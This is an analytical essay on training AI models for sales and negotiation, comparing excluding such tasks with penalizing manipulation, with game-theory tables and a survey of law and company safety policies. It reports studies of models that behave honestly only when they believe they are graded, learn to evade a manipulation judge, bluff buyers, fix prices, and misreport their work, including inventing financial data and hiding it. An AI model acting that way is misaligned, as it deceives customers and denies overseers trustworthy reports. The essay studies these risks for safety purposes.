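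A drift limit strong enough to prevent new ways of lying might also prevent a model from learning the negotiation skills it is being trained on. The Amazon buyer, for example, had to move a long way from its original habit of opening close to its budget. Cundy and Gleave's experiment couldn't measure this effect because their examples contained no skill to learn. Cundy and Gleave also say that developers of reasoning models now use ever weaker limits. A limit doesn't guarantee honesty by itself, since the grocery bargainers became less honest despite one.

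Auditing a sample of conversations works well against a tactic that the model uses often. A sample of 30 transcripts will almost certainly include a change of subject if the model does it half the time, but has only about a 26% chance of including one if the model does it in 1 conversation in 100. Auditors also have to recognise manipulation when they read it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are poor at sensing when a persuasive partner is saying false things, so auditors need the facts about the gearbox as much as the judge does.

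Human reviewers also have to take warnings seriously. Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors about training environments, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Reviewers who treat the judge's warnings as false alarms can make the overall system worse than the judge alone. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

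### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model could learn to hide manipulation by telling cleverer lies, but it could also learn to manipulate only when it thinks no one is grading its honesty. A second judge might never see this, because its tests would look like grading to the model too.

A study that OpenAI published in July 2026 gives some grounds for this concern. According to 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, the researchers trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about which of two harmless coding styles a grader preferred. They compared how often each copy used each style. They repeated this at several points in a long reinforcement learning run, and the difference between the copies grew. When the documents described the preferences of users and developers instead, the difference stayed near zero, so the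 model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

In one test from the same study, the model promised not to use a certain tool and then needed it to finish the job. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Apollo Research, which examined the same training, found that the model explicitly said it seemed to be in an alignment test in 20.6% of such tests, up from 2%. These versions had not yet had any safety training, so a finished model may behave better. The study also didn't involve a manipulation penalty, but such a penalty makes the score depend more on the judge's preferences, which this model was learning to pay attention to.

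An experiment at Anthropic found a similar dependence on grading. Researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model behaved no worse than the normal one when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or tried to persuade it to escape. It misbehaved in such cases when its instructions said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. It is partly good news that the misconduct didn't spread to everything the model did, but an ordinary honesty test with no visible score would have missed it. An AI seller whose instructions say the company will judge it by its monthly revenue is in a situation similar to a graded task.

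### The blind spot of exclusion

Supporters of penalties can reply that leaving the tasks out also hides problems. A model may look honest only because it has never had anything to gain from misleading a buyer. Since models can deceive without practice, such a model may manipulate buyers the first time a shop gives it a sales target, and the developer will have no training record from which to predict it.

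Training produces an unusually large record of a model's behaviour. The grocery bargainers made 1,024 attempts in every training step, so a tactic that a model used once in 1,000 attempts would turn up about 100 times in 100 steps. A separate test of 500 conversations would have a 61% chance of missing it entirely. Some of OpenAI's recent warnings came from records of this kind. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes six incidents from training or evaluation, including one in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI did not say how often such incidents happen, and it did not connect them to any penalty.

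However, a record reveals only the manipulation that the judge searching it can detect. If a penalty has taught the model to evade that judge, the judge may find nothing in a record that contains 100 cases, and this clean result may give the developer more confidence than having no record would.

A task left out of training can still be used as a test. Anthropic dropped business training for Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' simulation still revealed the model's price-fixing and its apparent fear of being caught. Tests can also stop the release of a deceptive model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed, among other problems, that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the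 company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

The reply therefore works best against a developer that excludes contested tasks and then never looks at them again. A more careful developer could have the model play the car seller in tens of thousands of conversations, with a sales target in its instructions, and have a judge count how often it manipulates, without training on the scores. The model would get no practice at evading the judge, so the count would stay as reliable as the judge was at the start. The developer would have to pay for all those conversations, and they wouldn't make the model a better negotiator.

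## Whether exclusion can last under commercial pressure

A developer that leaves contested tasks out of training gives up a skill that customers would pay for, and faces the same choice with each new model. When Anthropic reported removing such tasks, it said in the same document that it was working on replacement business training. How long another developer would keep excluding these tasks depends on what the skill is worth and on what its rivals do.

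### Demand for models that sell and bargain

Companies already use software to bargain for them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses automated negotiation with thousands of its smaller suppliers, and that Meta's tools help Facebook Marketplace sellers answer several buyers at once. The paper's source on Walmart dates from 2022, so the example is better evidence of demand for automated bargaining than for language models trained to bargain. Fliggy's price negotiator, which talks to real hotel managers, is closer to the kind of product a developer would give up by leaving bargaining tasks out of training.

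Liu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the Amazon buyer, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to sell. It has one product and three possible buyers, and can send up to seven messages, at most three to any one buyer. It isn't told which buyer has the largest budget. Its reward is the share it captures of the gap between its cost and the list price, or zero if it makes no sale, and it gets −1 for offering to sell below cost or breaking the format. No judge reads the messages. Training took 72 steps on a commercial training service, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

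The researchers compared the seller with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting. In a second test, they used five buyers with less predictable budgets and bargaining habits.

| Test | Seller | Negotiations ending in a sale | Share of the gap captured per sale | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers | Trained model | 82.8% | 70.0% | 0.58 |
| Three buyers | GPT-5.1 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 0.12 |
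| Five buyers | Trained model | 70.7% | 77.0% | 0.54 |
| Five buyers | GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 42.1% | 0.40 |

The trained seller's reward was nearly five times GPT-5.1's in the first test but only 35% higher in the second, partly because buyers in the second test chose their own opening bids. The highest bid usually came from the buyer with the most money, so finding that buyer took less skill. The advantage over a current assistant in a real market could be even smaller, because all the buyers were versions of one trained model and GPT-5.1 is older than the models in the recent vending tests. But many retailers would pay for an advantage much smaller than 35%.

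In one published transcript, the trained seller had a stroller caddy that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. It told a buyer "I cannot accept less than list price", but later sold the caddy to that same buyer for $32.50 and received a reward of 0.85. The Amazon buyer used the same kind of bluff over the cologne.

Telemarketing is another use. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make sales calls. The reward scores the model's reply by how closely it resembles a human expert's reply in meaning and length, and scores the model's reasoning partly by how likely it makes the expert's reply. This is not a contested task, because the customer's decision never enters the score. A developer could therefore keep a promise to exclude contested tasks and still train a model to sell by phone.

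What such a model learns depends on the experts it copies. In the paper's example, a busy customer asks whether the caller is trying to sell something. The expert doesn't answer, promises that the call will take only a minute, and offers free advertising credit. A model rewarded for resembling that reply would learn to dodge the question too, and nothing in the reward penalizes manipulation. The reward also ignores sales, but tactics that won sales can still reach the model because, during calls, the system gives it suggested replies from a library that the researchers built from successful past conversations.

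Thirty sales professionals played customers and preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 88.5% of comparisons. GPT-4 also rated the trained model as more factually correct in all six sales skills tested. But when customers raised objections, the trained model scored only 4.65 out of 10 for factual correctness, almost the same as a version trained only to imitate the experts. Zhang and colleagues released 2,000 simulated sales conversations and kept more than 8,000 real ones private.

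### What a large developer can withhold

These projects started from open models that anyone can download. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used an even smaller one, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on about 2,700 examples to change another model's opinion on disputed claims, measured on a seven-point scale. Training raised its average effect over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 points to 0.38. The model also became more persuasive with two listeners it hadn't trained against, so it had learned more than one listener's weaknesses.

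A large developer that leaves these tasks out therefore can't keep this skill from everyone else. But the trained model was far less persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, which moved the same listener by 1.27 points without any training in these tasks. Someone who wants a persuasive model would do better to use a large general one than to train a small one. The listeners were all models. Although 45 people reviewed conversations to check that the changes of opinion were plausible, the experiment didn't measure how much the training would help a model persuade people.

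These results suggest that commercial pressure to include training tasks will be stronger for negotiation than for persuasion. A large general model is already persuasive, so its developer loses little by leaving out persuasion tasks. In bargaining, a fairly small model with the right training beat a much more expensive one. Opus 4.8's supplier prices suggest how much it can cost to go without that training.

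### Two developers and one decision

An invented example shows how a rival's choice can affect whether a developer keeps excluding contested tasks. Two developers sell similar assistants, and each decides whether to train on these tasks. If only one trains, it gains 3 from new customers and the other loses 4. If both train, neither takes customers from the other. Training also lowers a developer's payoff by c, through liability and lost trust, whatever the rival does.

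| c | Training alone | Abstaining alone | Both train | Both abstain | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 | Both train |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | −4 | −3.5 | 0 | Both train or both abstain |
| 5 | −2 | −4 | −5 | 0 | Both abstain |

At c = 2, each developer does better by training, whatever the other does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −2 instead of −4 if the rival trains. Both therefore train and get −2, though each would get 0 if both abstained. At c = 5, each does better by abstaining, whatever the other does.

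If c is between 3 and 4, each developer does best by copying the other, so either outcome is stable. Two developers that trust each other can both stay at 0. But if one believes the other has started training, it will start too, even if the belief is false.

Real developers won't all have the same c. A start-up with no reputation to lose might have a c of 1 and train regardless. An established developer with a c of 3.5 could abstain alongside a similar rival, but against the start-up it would lose 4 by abstaining and only 3.5 by training. It would keep abstaining against a rival that trains regardless only if its c were above 4. Small research groups can already train negotiators, so 4 is the more realistic threshold.

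Training a model only to recognise dishonest offers could lower that threshold. Suppose it reduced the loss from abstaining while a rival trains from 4 to 2. A developer with a c of 2.5 would then abstain if its rival trained. But it would still gain 0.5 by training if its rival abstained, so in the stable outcome one developer would train and the other would abstain.

### How the law affects the cost

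The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect in February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

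Overpaying for a used car may not count as significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but the Act generally exempts earlier research and development. A developer can therefore train a seller on an outcome-only reward without breaking the ban, as long as the finished product doesn't manipulate people in the prohibited way. Even a large fine may add little to c if regulators rarely detect violations. With a 1% chance of detection, a fine of 7% of turnover has an expected cost of 0.07% of turnover.

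The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. It lists harmful manipulation, mainly of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to manage these risks throughout a model's life, including during training, and the code suggests filtering training data as one safeguard. The code comes closer than the ban to governing training tasks, but it doesn't forbid any particular task.

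The Act's documentation rules could make changes in training easier for regulators to detect. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to record their training methods and what they designed the model to optimize, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could then discover contested tasks that are missing from a published system card.

Consumer-protection law applies more directly to ordinary sales. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive pressure that are likely to change a consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. A dealer whose AI agent hid the faulty gearbox would probably violate the directive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices without proving that the company meant to deceive. Neither law depends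 on how the agent learned the tactic.

These laws mainly affect the business that uses the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A model's developer may bear such costs only indirectly, when businesses switch to a model less likely to get them into trouble. Deals between companies are also less protected, because the EU directive covers only consumers. If a purchasing agent invents a rival's quote, its owner mainly faces claims under contract and fraud law.

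### What company policies cover

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, defining a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps this threshold but still calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. A model that gets a buyer to overpay for a car by a few hundred dollars would fall far below this threshold.

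The framework requires safeguards against manipulation before a model that has reached the threshold is released outside the company. It explicitly doesn't require them for "further development", so it doesn't stop Google DeepMind from training on contested tasks. The company's research may be more relevant to the effects of those tasks, because Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring both how readily and how effectively models manipulate.

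One provision of Google DeepMind's framework could add to the competitive pressure. When the company judges whether a release is acceptably safe, it can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate added risk, but it makes a release easier to justify when a rival is careless. In the two-developer example, the rival's decision to train would then lower c as well as take customers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

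OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a severe risk and rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, which is not among the three tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by limiting political campaigning and lobbying and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that persuasion was also missing from the research categories, which cover possible severe risks that don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

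In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the changes to its safety practices include alignment safeguards earlier in development and stricter ones when it scales up later training. These changes could affect contested tasks, but the company was responding mainly to cybersecurity risks, and the article doesn't mention persuasion.

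OpenAI updated the Model Spec that October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists honesty and human agency among the updated spec's five main values, and reports that OpenAI acknowledged current models don't fully reflect the update. An AI seller trained to get signatures by any means would conflict with those values. But the Model Spec is a standard for how a model behaves, and OpenAI could try to meet it either by excluding such training or by penalizing manipulation.

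### Whether manipulation is worth the trouble

Commercial pressure would be weaker if manipulation added little profit. Much of the multi-buyer seller's advantage came from finding the buyer with the largest budget, which doesn't require lying. In the first test, the seller made 99.5% of its sales to that buyer, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1. It also kept its prices high, sometimes by making false claims about its limit. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a seller that simply repeated its asking price would have done as well.

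GPT-5.6 Sol won the vending competition while paying refunds, which also suggests that cheating customers isn't necessary for profit. A reward based on a single sale can overstate the value of hard bargaining. In the five-buyer test, the trained seller failed to make a sale in nearly 30% of negotiations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.1. A shop that wants customers to return might prefer GPT-5.1's approach, even though it earned less per negotiation.

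Businesses also have reason to want an honest agent. A company might not mind if its purchasing agent bluffs suppliers, but it would mind if the agent lied to the company's managers about what it had bought. If dishonesty toward suppliers carries over to managers, the company can't count on an agent to deceive only outsiders. A developer that excludes contested tasks from training could advertise the exclusion as an advantage.

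However, trust affects sales only when someone discovers the deception. A buyer who can't test the gearbox may never learn why the car broke down. Public tests such as Andon Labs' simulations can therefore raise c by giving businesses information about a model that its individual victims don't have.

Developers sometimes accept large costs for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI tightened its rules after a widely reported attack on another company. A comparable scandal is less likely when thousands of customers each pay $30 too much, even if their combined losses are greater.

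### How exclusion and penalties give way

A developer loses less revenue by penalizing manipulation than by excluding the tasks, so it has less reason to abandon the penalty. The penalized Old Bailey prosecutors, for example, still became more persuasive. Under exclusion, the model gets no practice on the tasks, and losing a few contracts may be enough to make the developer bring them back. If it does so in a hurry, it may not have a well-tested judge ready to detect manipulation.

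But a developer can weaken a penalty without appearing to abandon it. In the car example, a penalty weight of 0.5 favoured honesty when the judge caught 80% of hidden faults. If the developer lowers the weight to 0.35, hiding a fault earns 0.42 on average and honesty earns 0.40, so training gradually shifts the model towards hiding faults. The sales rate rises from 40% towards 70%, and the developer can still truthfully say that it penalizes manipulation.

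The person who lowers the penalty's weight may have a good reason, such as the judge flagging too many honest pitches. The developer could get the same result by narrowing the judge's definition of manipulation or telling it to ignore doubtful cases. An outside auditor would have to examine the weight, the judge's instructions and its error rates for each training run.

Exclusion is easier to audit because someone with access to the list of training tasks can check whether it includes negotiation or sales. If developers bring such tasks back, the model may also suddenly get better supplier prices in tests. But improved bargaining could have other causes, and the public usually can't see the task list, so it remains unclear whether business training returned for Fable 5 or Opus 5.

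Exclusion can also weaken gradually as a developer adds borderline tasks. A developer might add a simulated shop that mostly involves ordering stock, then let suppliers negotiate, then score the model on profit. It might also use a reward like AI-Salesman's. To prevent this, the developer would need a written definition of the excluded tasks and someone outside the product team to apply it.

### Separate models for negotiation

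A developer could train a narrow model for negotiation and keep contested tasks out of its general assistant. The multi-buyer seller shows that a specialist doesn't have to be very large, and Liu and colleagues recommend small, specialised models for procurement and supply chains. If such a model learned to deceive, the dishonesty wouldn't directly affect the assistant that answers medical questions or writes code. The developer could also restrict the specialist to certain customers and give it stricter rules than would be workable for a general assistant.

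In the multi-buyer experiment, the seller chose a buyer and a price separately from its message. A developer could train the specialist to make only those two choices and have the general assistant write the messages, much as Meta separated moves from messages in CICERO. This would keep the reward from directly strengthening lies in the messages. It would probably preserve the skill of finding the best customer, but nobody has tested how much bargaining power the seller would lose.

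Keeping the specialist model separate from the assistant protects the assistant's users more than the people the specialist deals with. If a seller's model misleads a car buyer about the gearbox, the buyer is harmed just as much when selling cars is all the model does. The specialist would still need a penalty or some other safeguard, and a small company that trains one from an open model may lack both the staff to build a good judge of manipulation and a reputation that gives it a reason to try.

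Training a separate model for contested tasks could also increase the total amount of such training. For a large developer, part of c is the risk that these tasks will make its main product dishonest. A separate model removes much of that risk, so c might fall from 5 to 2 for a developer that would otherwise have abstained. Both developers would then train specialist models on the tasks and keep them out of their general assistants, but neither would gain an advantage over the other.

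The two models might not stay separate, either. Customers may prefer one agent that can find suppliers, bargain with them and manage the stock, as the vending test requires. Developers also often train new models on text that older ones wrote. If the specialist's successful negotiations enter the assistant's training data, the assistant could learn the specialist's tactics by imitation, without being rewarded for a sale. A developer that keeps two models therefore has to keep both the specialist's tasks and its transcripts out of the assistant's training.
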